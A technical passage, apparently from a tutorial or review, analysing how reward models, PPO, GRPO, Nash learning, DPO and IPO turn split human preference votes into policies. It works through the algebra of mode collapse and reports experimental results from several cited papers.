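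| Helpfulness, same prediction for all | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Correctness, diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness, same prediction for all | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |

The diffusion model did better than the simple baseline on every measure of helpfulness but worse on two of the three measures of correctness, so it had learned only part of how people's ratings vary from one response to another.

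It produced separate clusters more often when people disagreed. For helpfulness, it did so on 63.2% of responses that received both low and high human ratings, but also on 37.6% of responses whose human ratings were at most one point apart. A clustered prediction is therefore weak evidence that a particular response is contested.

### What PPO needs as a single number

PPO needs one number for each response, even if the reward model represents disagreement as a distribution of rewards. The developer has to choose a rule for turning that distribution into a score, and different rules favour different responses.

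Suppose seven annotators give response A a reward of 1, three give it 0, and all ten give another response, E, a reward of 0.6. Three rules from this research give:

| Rule | Score of A | Score of E | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.60 | A |
| Mean minus 0.4 standard deviations | 0.52 | 0.60 | E |
| Lowest 1% of rewards | 0 | 0.60 | E |

The mean ignores disagreement, since a response that everyone rates 0.7 would score the same as A. The other two rules penalise disagreement, which makes them useful for safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. A standard reward model did so on 25.1% of the prompts. The version of their method with fixed reward levels did so on 32.1% with the mean, but on only 13.4% with the lowest 1%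 of rewards. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2% under either rule. On questions of taste or values, the same penalty would push the policy away from any answer that a minority dislikes.

Wang and colleagues trained a policy with reinforcement learning, using the mean of the diffusion model's samples as the reward. The policy scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for policies trained with two conventional reward models. Because averaging discards the disagreement, this result does not show that information about disagreement helped. In a separate test of choosing the best of several responses, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean improved accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points in every setting.

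None of these rules gives PPO the target of answering A seven times in ten, because each one only makes some responses score higher than others. Instead of choosing a rule, Halpern and colleagues train a separate policy for each reward model. Each time a user asks a question, they pick one policy at random according to the weights. Eight reward models therefore require eight training runs and eight stored policies. Each run uses an ordinary single score, and only the weights represent the split.

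## What PPO does with a split once it is a reward

PPO can turn a modest majority into a near-certain answer. In the running example, a reward model fitted to all ten votes scores A 0.85 above B, which is the log-odds of a 70/30 vote. A policy trained on those scores may answer A in 70% of samples or in 99.98%, depending on the penalty strength β and the reference model.

### One PPO step

Suppose the policy and the reference model both give A and B a probability of 0.5, and the reward model scores A at 0.85 and B at 0. One step of training then goes as follows:

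1. The policy samples a response to the prompt, say A.
2. The reward model scores it at 0.85.
3. The training code subtracts the KL penalty, β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. This is zero on the first step, when the policy and the reference model are still identical.
4. PPO subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the average reward on this prompt. Here the average is 0.42, so A has an advantage of +0.42. A sampled B would have had an advantage of −0.42.
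5. PPO changes the policy's weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The last step includes a limit on the size of the change. If ρ is the new probability of the response divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, and a is the advantage, PPO maximises

min(ρa, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) a)

where the clip function holds ρ between the two bounds, and ε is often 0.2. Once A's probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, raising it further gains nothing until the policy draws new samples. (For longer responses, PPO applies the limit to each token.) Clipping affects the speed of training and not where it ends. Within that limit, A could still go from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.72, 0.86 and almost 1 in four updates.

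PPO needs a single number per response because it multiplies the gradient of that response's log-probability by the advantage. The sign of the advantage determines whether the response becomes more or less likely, and its size determines by how much.

### Expected reward without a penalty

Without the penalty, the average push on A's logit is

p(A) p(B) [r(A) − r(B)]

This is positive whenever A has the higher score and the policy still gives both answers some probability. A vote of 51 to 49 produces a gap of only 0.04, which makes training slower but leads to the same result. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use this 51% example in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* to show that maximising expected reward makes a model give the majority's answer every time. This happens because an average of scores is highest when all the weight is on the highest score.

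Some implementations remove even the difference in speed. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a relative of PPO, samples a group of responses to one prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. In its usual form, it also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This cancels the size of the gap between the rewards for A and B, which is how the reward model represents the annotators' split. If a group contains five A's and five B's, each A has an advantage of +1 and each B an advantage of −1, whether the annotators split 51/49 or 99/1.

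The KL penalty can keep the policy from putting all its probability on one answer. This table compares PPO's average push on A's logit with the push from supervised fine-tuning on all ten votes, for a policy with two answers and a reference model that gives them equal probability.

| Policy's probability of A | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward alone | Penalty with β = 1 | Penalty with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
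| 0.5 | +0.20 | +0.21 | +0.21 | +0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0 | +0.18 | 0 | +0.16 |
| 0.99 | −0.29 | +0.008 | −0.037 | +0.004 |

With β = 1, A's probability settles at 0.7, as it does under supervised fine-tuning. With β = 0.1, PPO is still raising it at 0.99. The bottom row also shows how slowly PPO restores a minority answer that has become rare. In supervised fine-tuning, three out of ten records contain B regardless of what the model outputs, but PPO gets information about B only when the policy samples it, which happens once in a hundred responses when A's probability is 0.99.

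### The optimum with a KL penalty

The penalised objective for one prompt is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]

To find its maximum, define a candidate policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

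The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So the optimum is π*, where π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

For two answers, the constant Z cancels:

π*(A)/π*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × exp([r(A) − r(B)]/β)

In the running example, the reward gap is ln(7/3). If the reference model gives both options equal probability and β = 1, the odds are 7 to 3, which matches the votes exactly. If β = 0.1, the odds are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,780 to 1.

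| Annotators who prefer A | A's share with β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

In these calculations, the reward model represents the vote exactly and the optimiser finds the best possible policy. So in practice, better annotation, a larger reward model or longer training would only bring the policy closer to 4,780 to 1.

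*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents collapse, since the optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference model could produce. That is true, but the guarantee has little practical value because a user would have to ask thousands of times to see B once.

When the reference model gives A and B equal probability, β affects their shares in the same way as a sampling temperature. For one-letter answers, a developer could in principle undo β = 0.1 by restricting the output to A and B and sampling at a temperature of 10, but that temperature would produce nonsense in free text.

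The reference model rarely gives both answers equal probability, and its odds multiply the odds set by the reward. With β = 1 and votes split 70/30 for A, a reference model that answers A 90% of the time leads to a policy that does so 95% of the time, and one that answers A 10% of the time leads to 21%. A reference model that already matches the votes leads to 84/16, because the votes count twice, first in the reference model and then in the reward.

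Developers do not usually choose β with this in mind. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models set a target for the KL divergence and used a controller to keep the divergence near it, adjusting β by at most 2% at a time. An early variant of PPO doubled or halved β for the same purpose. Such a controller limits how far the policy moves in total, regardless of the vote on any item. The matching value of β = 1 also assumes that rewards are in log-odds, as Bradley–Terry scores are. Multiplying all the scores by ten gives β = 1 the effect that β = 0.1 had before.

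### Preference collapse and the entropy term

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a trained model virtually ignores a minority preference. They define the target, a preference-matching policy, as

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

with the sum over all possible responses. On the running item this is 70/30. They want it only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste. A restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, for instance, needs to know whether its customers split 90/10 or 20/80.

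They attribute collapse mainly to the reference model. They sampled two responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B (Meta language models with 7 billion and 1.3 billion parameters) and compared the probabilities. The reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. Length is a likely cause of this imbalance, though they leave the question open. Because token probabilities multiply, a response that is fifty tokens longer can be many orders of magnitude less likely, however good it is. Multiplying the reward model's odds by such an extreme ratio leaves them with almost no effect on the result. Other divergences of the same family (f-divergences) don't help, because the reference model's odds stay in the formula.

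They then ask which penalty would give the matching policy. Let R(π) be a term added to the reward that depends only on the response's probability. At the maximum, r + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for every response. The matching policy has r = log π plus a constant, so the condition becomes

(πR)′ = −log π + constant

and integrating gives R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The constants have no effect on which policy is best, which leaves −log π. Its average is the entropy of the policy. The developer should therefore drop the reference model and maximise expected reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy. Reinforcement learning researchers have long added entropy to rewards, but with an adjustable weight, and any other weight distorts the split in the same way as β.

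This failed when applied directly to text. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is per token, rose from about 7 to 2,344, and its responses no longer read as language. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so almost all possible responses are gibberish, and entropy rewards spreading probability over them.

The same weakness would affect sensible text. Suppose there are 10 ways to word A and 100 ways to word B, and annotators care only about the opinion. The matching policy gives each wording of A a weight of 7 and each wording of B a weight of 3, so A's share is 70 out of 370, or 19%. The policy matches the reward model on every pair of responses but favors B, the minority opinion. An ordinary KL penalty avoids this problem because it multiplies the reference model's probability for every wording of an opinion by the same factor, but it keeps the reference model's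 bias between opinions.

Xiao and colleagues propose a conditional version for practical use. It applies the entropy term where the reference model's probability is at least α and the ordinary penalty elsewhere, which keeps the policy from producing gibberish. They prove that a version of this gives the right shares among the responses above the threshold. In their experiments, they set α between 0.1 and 0.5, which makes sense only for single tokens, since a hundred-token response almost never has a probability that high. The proof is about whole responses, so it does not strictly cover their experiments.

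They trained both models with PPO on a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. To measure how closely the policy matched the reward model, they sampled two responses to each test prompt and calculated the KL divergence of the policy's relative probabilities from the reward model's. The table shows their two main results from 2024, along with OPT-1.3B at β = 1.

| Model | Training | Divergence | Average length | Perplexity | Entropy |
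|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Standard | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Matching, α = 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | Standard | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | Matching, α = 0.5 | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 1 | Standard | 1.17 | 89 | 6.64 | 1.84 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 1 | Matching, α = 0.5 | 0.89 | 241 | 6.78 | 1.57 |

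The divergence fell by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. The OPT figure is hard to interpret because Xiao and colleagues divide the reward scores by β before using them as the target. At β = 0.1, a learned gap of 0.85 becomes a target of 4,780 to 1, so a policy could score well without reflecting the minority's preference. The comparison at β = 1, where OPT's divergence fell by 24%, is fairer.

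Even the improved policies were far from matching the reward model. A policy has a divergence of 1.57 on a pair if it is certain of a response to which the reward model gives only a 21% chance. Responses also became more than twice as long, and their entropy fell, although the method is meant to preserve variety. The divergences compare the policy with a reward model, and the experiments did not check either against human votes on the same item. The algebra is sound, but these experiments are weak evidence that the conditional version produces responses that reflect how human votes split.

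### Answers with equal rewards

The optimal policy can favor one answer even when both have the same reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when rewards are equal, the exponential factor in the odds formula is 1, so the policy's odds are the same as the reference model's. Suppose annotators split 50/50, so that A and B have equal scores, and the reference model answers A 90% of the time. The optimal policy also answers A 90% of the time, whether β is 1 or 0.001, because lowering β only amplifies differences in reward, and here there is no difference.

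Equal rewards are common when a program marks each answer right or wrong. They are uncommon on contested items, but they occur exactly where people are most divided.

GX-Chen and colleagues describe collapse as the correct result of the objective. The gradient of the penalised reward is the gradient of the reverse KL divergence from the policy to π*, so PPO is already matching a distribution, π*. That distribution is a poor target if the goal is variety, and a better optimiser or more exploration cannot change it.

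Reverse KL has a reputation for concentrating on one answer and forward KL for covering them all, so an obvious remedy is to penalise KL(π_ref‖π) instead of KL(π‖π_ref). GX-Chen and colleagues show that the intuition does not carry over. Changing the penalty changes the target distribution itself, and the new gradient is not that of a forward KL divergence to any such target. Setting the derivative of the new objective to zero gives the optimum

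π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. On the running item with an even reference model, this gives A 68% with β = 1 and 94% with β = 0.1. The minority answer fades much more slowly than under the usual penalty, but it still fades. If the rewards are equal, the denominator is the same for every answer and the policy copies the reference model exactly, as before. The forward penalty, like the reverse one, compares the policy with the reference model and not with the annotators' shares.

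Their own remedy changes the reward. Two answers have equal probability at the optimum when

r(B) − r(A) = β log [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)]

The method, called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first selects the sampled answers that are good enough and uses one with a high reference probability as the anchor. It then raises the rewards of the other good answers until this equation holds. If A and B both score 1, the reference model splits 90/10 between them and β is 0.1, B's reward rises to 1.22 and the optimum becomes 50/50. Poor answers keep their rewards, and the policy stays close to the reference model on prompts with no good answer.

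In tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules, MARA increased variety without lowering quality. However, it is designed to give all good answers equal shares rather than to match a vote. On the running item, it would give 50/50 if both answers pass the threshold, and almost no B if only A does. A developer could use the same algebra to target 70/30, but would then be building the reward from a known target distribution.

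### Dividing the reward by the answer's probability

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to a different part of the calculation. Expected reward weights each answer by its current probability, so common answers get larger updates than rare ones. If p(y) is an answer's probability and a(y) its advantage, the log-odds of A against B change at the rate

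p(A) a(A) − p(B) a(B)

Even if A and B have equal rewards, the more common one gains probability faster. Both have a positive advantage as long as the policy still samples some worse answer, but the more common one gets larger updates, and these grow as its lead grows. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable for this reason. Their claim holds when the objective is expected reward alone. With a KL penalty, the optimum is the one derived above, which can be lopsided or balanced.

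Their correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the policy's current probability of giving it, and treats that probability as a constant when computing the gradient. The multiplier cancels, and an answer's logit changes at the rate

r(y) − p(y) Σ r(y′)

which is zero when p(y) = r(y)/Σ r(y′). The policy becomes proportional to the reward itself, where the standard objective makes it depend on the exponential of the reward. A KL penalty then only pulls the shares towards those of the reference model.

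This requires rewards that are never negative, and the result depends on where zero is set. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, because only the gaps between them affect the loss. With scores of 0.85 for A and 0 for B, the policy would never answer B. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the reward model's predictions unchanged but changes the policy's split to 65/35, and adding 10 instead changes it to 52/48. To reproduce the vote, the reward must be the vote share or the exponential of the score, which is proportional to the vote share here.

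With shares of 0.7 and 0.3 as rewards, the rate of change is 0.7 − p(A) for A and 0.3 − p(B) for B. On average, this update matches supervised fine-tuning on the soft label. Reinforcement learning can therefore preserve the split in sampled answers, provided the shares are the rewards and the training corrects for how often the policy gives each answer.

Sinha and colleagues built the correction into GRPO by counting how often each answer appears in the group. If nine of ten samples are A and one is B, the scaled rewards are 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 and 0.3/0.1 = 3, so B gains. If all ten are A, the scaled rewards are equal and B gains nothing. Counting is easy for one-letter answers, but free text requires deciding which responses express the same opinion.

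They tested inverse scaling on a grid with several separate high-reward regions, where the target was to end in each cell with probability proportional to its reward. On the two-dimensional grid, ordinary GRPO ended up in one region, and so did FlowRL, a method designed to match a reward distribution. Inverse scaling reached all the regions and cut the distance from the target from 0.028 to 0.003. With four dimensions the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. Because the rewards came from a formula, the test shows that the correction works as the algebra predicts, but not how well it would work with noisy human votes.

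### When Nash learning keeps a mixture

Nash learning uses vote shares on pairs of responses instead of a score for each response. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) trains a preference model to predict those shares. The policy plays a game against an opponent where each side produces a response and receives the model's predicted vote share for that response as its payoff. The game's Nash equilibrium is a policy that no opponent beats on average.

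Training looks much like the PPO step described above, without the clipping. The policy samples one response, and an opponent, a blend of the current policy and the reference model, samples another. The vote share minus a baseline of 0.5 replaces the advantage, and a KL penalty applies as before. Each update still uses a single number, but that number depends on both responses.

A Nash policy can preserve variety that would be lost with a reward model. Munos and colleagues imagine three almost equally common types of people, each with a preference between only one pair of three responses. The first type prefers the second response to the first, the second type prefers the first to the third, and the third type prefers the third to the second. If the first type is slightly rarer, for example 30% against 35% for each of the others, the first response has the highest score and a policy that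 maximises reward always gives it. If the first type is slightly more common, that policy switches entirely to the second response. The Nash policy gives the three responses 35%, 35% and 30% of the time in the first case, and these shares change only slightly as the population changes.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that Nash learning produces a mixture of responses if and only if no response beats every other by a majority. They assume that no votes are tied and that the KL penalty is negligible. Under these assumptions, a mixture arises only when majorities form a circle, and it always contains at least three responses.

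A split between two answers therefore never survives. If the policy answers A with probability p and its opponent with probability p′, the policy's average vote share on the running item is

0.5 + 0.2(p − p′)

which is highest at p = 1 whatever the opponent does. A 51/49 split gives the same result, with 0.01 in place of 0.2.

Liu and colleagues are more optimistic about realistic settings, where the number of possible responses is huge. They prove that if annotators rank the responses at random, with no response too heavily favoured, the chance that one response beats all the others falls towards zero as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, it falls roughly as one over the square root of that number. Under these assumptions, mixtures should be the normal case when there are many possible responses.

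However, a policy can give varied responses that all express the same opinion. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, use a concept from voting theory called the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that all beat every response outside it. A policy trained with Nash learning gives only responses from this set. If seven of ten annotators prefer any wording of A to any wording of B, the Smith set contains only wordings of A, so the policy may vary its phrasing but will never express the minority's view.

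The shares in a mixture also don't have to match the shares of people. In the earlier circle of three rankings, 30% of people liked B best, but the Nash policy gave B only 20% of the time.

Shi and colleagues asked whether a different payoff could fix this. They prove that no payoff that is a smooth function of the pairwise vote shares makes the matching policy the unique solution in general, even when votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A payoff that depends on the total number of possible responses could work, but for text that number is enormous and unknown.

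A KL penalty restores some probability to the minority answer, as it does in PPO. With an even reference model and a penalty strength of τ, the odds of A against B in the penalised game are exp(0.2/τ), so τ = 0.1 gives A 88% and τ = 0.24 gives about 70%. Matching a 90/10 vote would need τ = 0.18, so no single setting matches both items. PPO with β = 1 and an even reference model would match both.

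## DPO with binary, repeated and soft preference labels

DPO has the same optimum as PPO with a KL penalty, but it learns directly from recorded pairs of responses. A developer can represent a 7–3 vote for response A over response B as ten separate records or as one record with a soft label of 0.7. The trained model stores the vote correctly in both cases, but it produces A in 70% of samples only under conditions that developers rarely meet.

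### From the penalised optimum to a loss on pairs

At the penalised optimum, a response's probability is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). Rafailov and colleagues rearrange this formula to give the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

The constant Z is too expensive to compute for text, but it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's:

r(A) − r(B) = βh, with h = log [π(A)/π(B)] − log [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)]

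The quantity h is the change in the log-odds of A against B since the start of training. If the reference model chooses A and B equally often and the trained policy chooses A 70% of the time, h is ln(7/3), or 0.85. If the reference model already chose A 70% of the time, h is zero for the same policy.

Putting βh into the Bradley–Terry model gives P(A ≻ B) = σ(βh). The DPO loss is −log σ(βh) for a record in which A won and −log σ(−βh) for one in which B won. This is the reward model's loss with βh in place of the score gap, so the policy also serves as the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every Bradley–Terry reward function corresponds to some policy, up to a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect preferences.

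### Ten records or one soft label

Each record is binary, but the average loss over all ten votes is

L(h) = −0.7 log σ(βh) − 0.3 log σ(−βh)

Its derivative is β[σ(βh) − 0.7], which is zero only when βh = ln(7/3). A single record with a soft label of 0.7 has the same loss, because its formula weights the two outcomes by 0.7 and 0.3. Researchers call this version conservative DPO, and *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (Furuta et al., 2024) describes it as the most representative method that uses soft labels. Standard DPO code can therefore learn from a split vote without changes, as long as nobody removes the minority's records.

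The two kinds of record balance because of a weight in DPO's gradient. Each record raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, in proportion to the probability the model gives the opposite result. When σ(βh) is 0.7, a record for A has a weight of 0.3 and a record for B has a weight of 0.7, so seven records for A cancel three for B (7 × 0.3 = 3 × 0.7). With equal weights, the seven would always outweigh the three and h would keep growing. Rafailov and colleagues included the weight for a different reason, which was that the model's text could degenerate without it.

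### Why the answers are rarely 70/30

At the minimum, h = ln(7/3)/β, which gives the same odds as PPO with a perfect reward model. The policy matches the votes when β = 1 and the reference model answers A half the time. Other settings can match only by coincidence. For example, with β = 0.5, a reference model that answers A 30% of the time leads to a policy that answers A 70% of the time, but these settings would not match a 90/10 vote.

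Developers usually choose β for the quality of the responses. When Furuta and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 with ordinary DPO on a planning task, 0.1 worked best. At that setting, if the reference model gives A and B equal probability, a soft label of 0.7 trains the model to produce A in 99.98% of samples. Anyone who has both the trained and reference models can still recover the 70% vote by computing σ(βh) from their log-probabilities.

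A developer who wants answers split 70/30 could calculate the soft label that produces that split. The required label is σ(βh), where h is the target log-odds minus the reference model's log-odds.

| Reference model's probability of A | h needed for 70/30 answers | Soft label needed with β = 1 | Soft label needed with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.04 | 0.95 | 0.576 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.521 |
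| 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | −1.35 | 0.21 | 0.466 |

These labels no longer record what people prefer. In the last row, the label favours B although most annotators chose A, because the reference model gives A too often and training has to correct this. When β is small, small errors in fitting the label also cause large changes in the model's answers. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equally often, a model that fits the label as 0.531 instead of 0.521 will answer A about 78% of the time.

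The loss also does not fix how probable either response is, because it depends only on the ratio between the two. Suppose the reference model gives A and B 10% each and everything else 80%. With β = 1, a policy that gives them 7% and 3% has the same loss as one that gives them 0.7% and 0.3%. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out this weakness in both DPO and the related method IPO. Furuta and colleagues saw its effect in practice when DPO lowered the probability of both preferred and dispreferred responses. This hardly matters for one-letter answers, but with free text the lost probability goes to responses that nobody compared, and the votes give no information about which opinions those responses express.

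### Majority labels and fixed smoothing

If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, h grows without limit, as the score gap does in a reward model. Changing β affects how fast h grows but can't stop it. Even a little training changes the policy a lot. With β = 0.1 and a reference model split evenly between the two answers, reducing the loss from its starting value of 0.693 to 0.5 already requires a policy that answers A 98.7% of the time.

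PPO has some protection here that DPO lacks. The gap between a reward model's scores is usually finite because its training stops early or is limited in other ways, and PPO's KL penalty then counteracts a fixed gap. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports the concern that DPO loses this protection by dropping the reward model, and so may converge to a policy that always gives the same response.

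Label smoothing restores a finite optimum. If every pair has a target of 0.9, the optimum is βh = ln 9, whether the vote was 10 to 0 or 6 to 4. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, the policy would answer A 90% of the time in both cases.

### IPO and its finite target

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the Bradley–Terry score with the vote share itself. The policy maximises the chance that an annotator prefers its response to a comparison response, minus a KL penalty of strength τ. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* sets out, the optimum is

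π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(s(y)/τ)

where s(y) is the response's average vote share against the comparison responses. A vote share can never exceed 1, while a Bradley–Terry score has no upper limit, so IPO's optimum stays finite even for a unanimous vote.

In training, each record for A contributes (h − 1/(2τ))² to the loss, and each record for B contributes (h + 1/(2τ))². If a share p of the votes goes to A, the average is lowest at

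h = (2p − 1)/(2τ)

On the running item, this is 0.2/τ. With τ = 0.1 and an even reference model, h is 2 and the policy answers A 88% of the time. The penalised Nash game gives the same result, because both methods reward average vote share. A soft-label version of IPO uses (2p − 1)/(2τ) directly as the target in its loss and has the same optimum.

IPO's target rises in a straight line with the vote share, while matching the votes would require it to follow the log-odds. The two nearly agree for close votes if τ = 0.25:

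| Annotators who prefer A | A's share with τ = 0.25 | A's share with τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 73% |
| 70% | 69% | 88% |
| 90% | 83% | 98% |
| 100% | 88% | 99.3% |

With an evenly split reference model, IPO can come close to the human shares on contested items, but it still answers B 12% of the time when nobody prefers B.

This match fails when the reference model gives the two responses unequal probabilities. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes IPO as regression towards a fixed margin above the reference model's log-ratio. For a unanimous vote for A with τ = 0.1, the margin is 5, which multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by about 148. If the reference model makes B more than about 148 times as likely as A, the trained model will still favour B. Ratios that large are common between whole texts of different lengths.

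With more than two responses, the choice of comparisons also matters. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives IPO's optimum as an explicit function of the vote shares, the reference model and how the developer samples responses. Suppose the running item also has a poor response C, which the seven annotators rank last and the three dissenters rank between B and A. A gets 70% of the vote against C, and B gets 100%. If C makes up a fraction m of the comparison responses, the gap s(A) − s(B) is 0.2 − 0.5m. Once C makes up more than 40% of them, training moves the policy from A towards B.

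### Weighted geometric averaging

Furuta and colleagues use the soft label in a different way. Where the DPO loss contains the probability of the preferred response, they substitute π(A)^p π(B)^(1−p), a weighted geometric average of the two probabilities. Where it contains the probability of the dispreferred response, they swap the exponents. They do the same for the reference model. The logarithms then simplify, and the loss for a pair becomes

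−log σ(β(2p − 1)h)

On the running item, this loss is −log σ(0.4βh). Its slope, −0.4β[1 − σ(0.4βh)], is negative at every finite h, so the loss has no finite optimum. It reduces the gradient on contested pairs but still pushes the model towards the majority's choice, much as majority labels do. The only exception is an even vote, where the loss is constant and the pair has no effect.

The next table shows the push on h, divided by β, for three ways of training on the 7–3 vote.

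| βh | Share preferring A that the model implies | Majority label | Soft label | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 0.85 | 70% | +0.30 | 0 | +0.17 |
| 3 | 95% | +0.05 | −0.25 | +0.09 |

Soft labels and geometric averaging start with the same push, but only the soft label stops h at the human share. By the last row, the push from geometric averaging is even larger than that from the majority label.

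With an even reference model and a penalty strength of 0.1 (β for DPO, τ for IPO), the treatments of the running item lead to these optima:

| Treatment | h at the optimum | Share of A answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, majority label | none, h keeps growing | approaches 100% |
| DPO, every label smoothed to 0.9 | 22.0 | over 99.99% |
| DPO, ten votes or a soft label of 0.7 | 8.5 | 99.98% |
| IPO, ten votes or a soft label of 0.7 | 2.0 | 88% |
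| DPO, geometric averaging | none, h keeps growing | approaches 100% |

The geometric version of IPO has a finite optimum that does not depend on the size of the majority. Its loss is (2p − 1)² times the loss for a majority label, so a 7–3 vote has the same target as a unanimous one but a smaller weight.

### Experiments with simulated soft labels

Furuta and colleagues, who were not trying to reproduce splits, object that conservative DPO fits the preference distribution too faithfully. They tested this on an artificial problem with 100 possible actions, rewards that rise linearly, and training data clustered around two of the actions. Conservative DPO recovered the data distribution accurately, including a peak among the low-reward actions, while ordinary DPO and geometric averaging moved probability to high-reward actions. Furuta and colleagues count the accurate fit as a failure because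 a model that always gives its most probable answer would then give a poor one. For a developer who wants the model to keep the human split, the same result is a reason to use conservative DPO.

Their main experiments used PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on summaries, conversations and everyday plans. The soft labels came from a larger model, PaLM 2-L, not from people. Each label was based on the relative probabilities PaLM 2-L gave to the answers "(1)" and "(2)" when comparing a pair, averaged over both orders of the responses. These labels measure one model's confidence, which may differ from the share of people who would prefer a response. Most pairs in the existing datasets received labels between 0.95 and 1, so the researchers built new pairs with less one-sided preferences.

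The table shows how often PaLM 2-L preferred the trained model's response to one of its own.

| Training | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, binary labels | 16.9% | 86.2% | 75.4% | 83.2% |
| Conservative DPO, soft labels | 17.2% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| DPO, geometric averaging | 19.3% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 85.5% |

Geometric averaging performed best on every dataset. On a version of the planning data without any labels of 0.8 or higher, conservative DPO fell further behind, scoring 68.6% against 86.9% for geometric averaging. PaLM 2-L supplied the labels, the competing responses and the verdicts, so the results partly measure how well each method learned PaLM 2-L's preferences. All the responses were sampled at temperature 0, so the results don't show how much variety each method preserved.

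In a second test, which is more relevant to stored preferences, Furuta and colleagues used each trained policy as a reward model and checked which response it favoured in new pairs of plans. Ordinary DPO was right on 94.0% of pairs like those in its training data, but on only 61.6% of pairs that included GPT-4 responses and 66.3% of pairs that included GPT-3.5 responses. Conservative DPO had the best average accuracy. Soft labels apparently helped the model record the preferences more accurately but made its top answers worse, which is consistent with the algebra.

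### Soft labels from human votes

In *FGD-Align*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained with soft labels derived from people's judgments in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They used the conservative DPO loss, with a separate label for each pair. The label combines how many people prefer a response with how strongly they prefer it. A slight preference for A counts as 0.7 and a clear one as 0.9, with 0.3 and 0.1 for B. If everyone slightly prefers A, the label is about 0.7, the same as the vote share on the running item. The method also gives less weight to annotators who are far from the consensus, which partly removes dissent before training begins.

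They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on 200 high-agreement and 200 high-disagreement pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref, their method reached 90.0% accuracy on the high-agreement pairs, compared with 79.5% for DPO on majority labels. The AUROC for telling high-disagreement pairs from high-agreement ones rose from 0.751 to 0.812, while fixed smoothing of 0.1 or 0.2 gave only 0.55. This is further evidence that labels must vary from pair to pair, although the differences also reflect the new way of combining votes.

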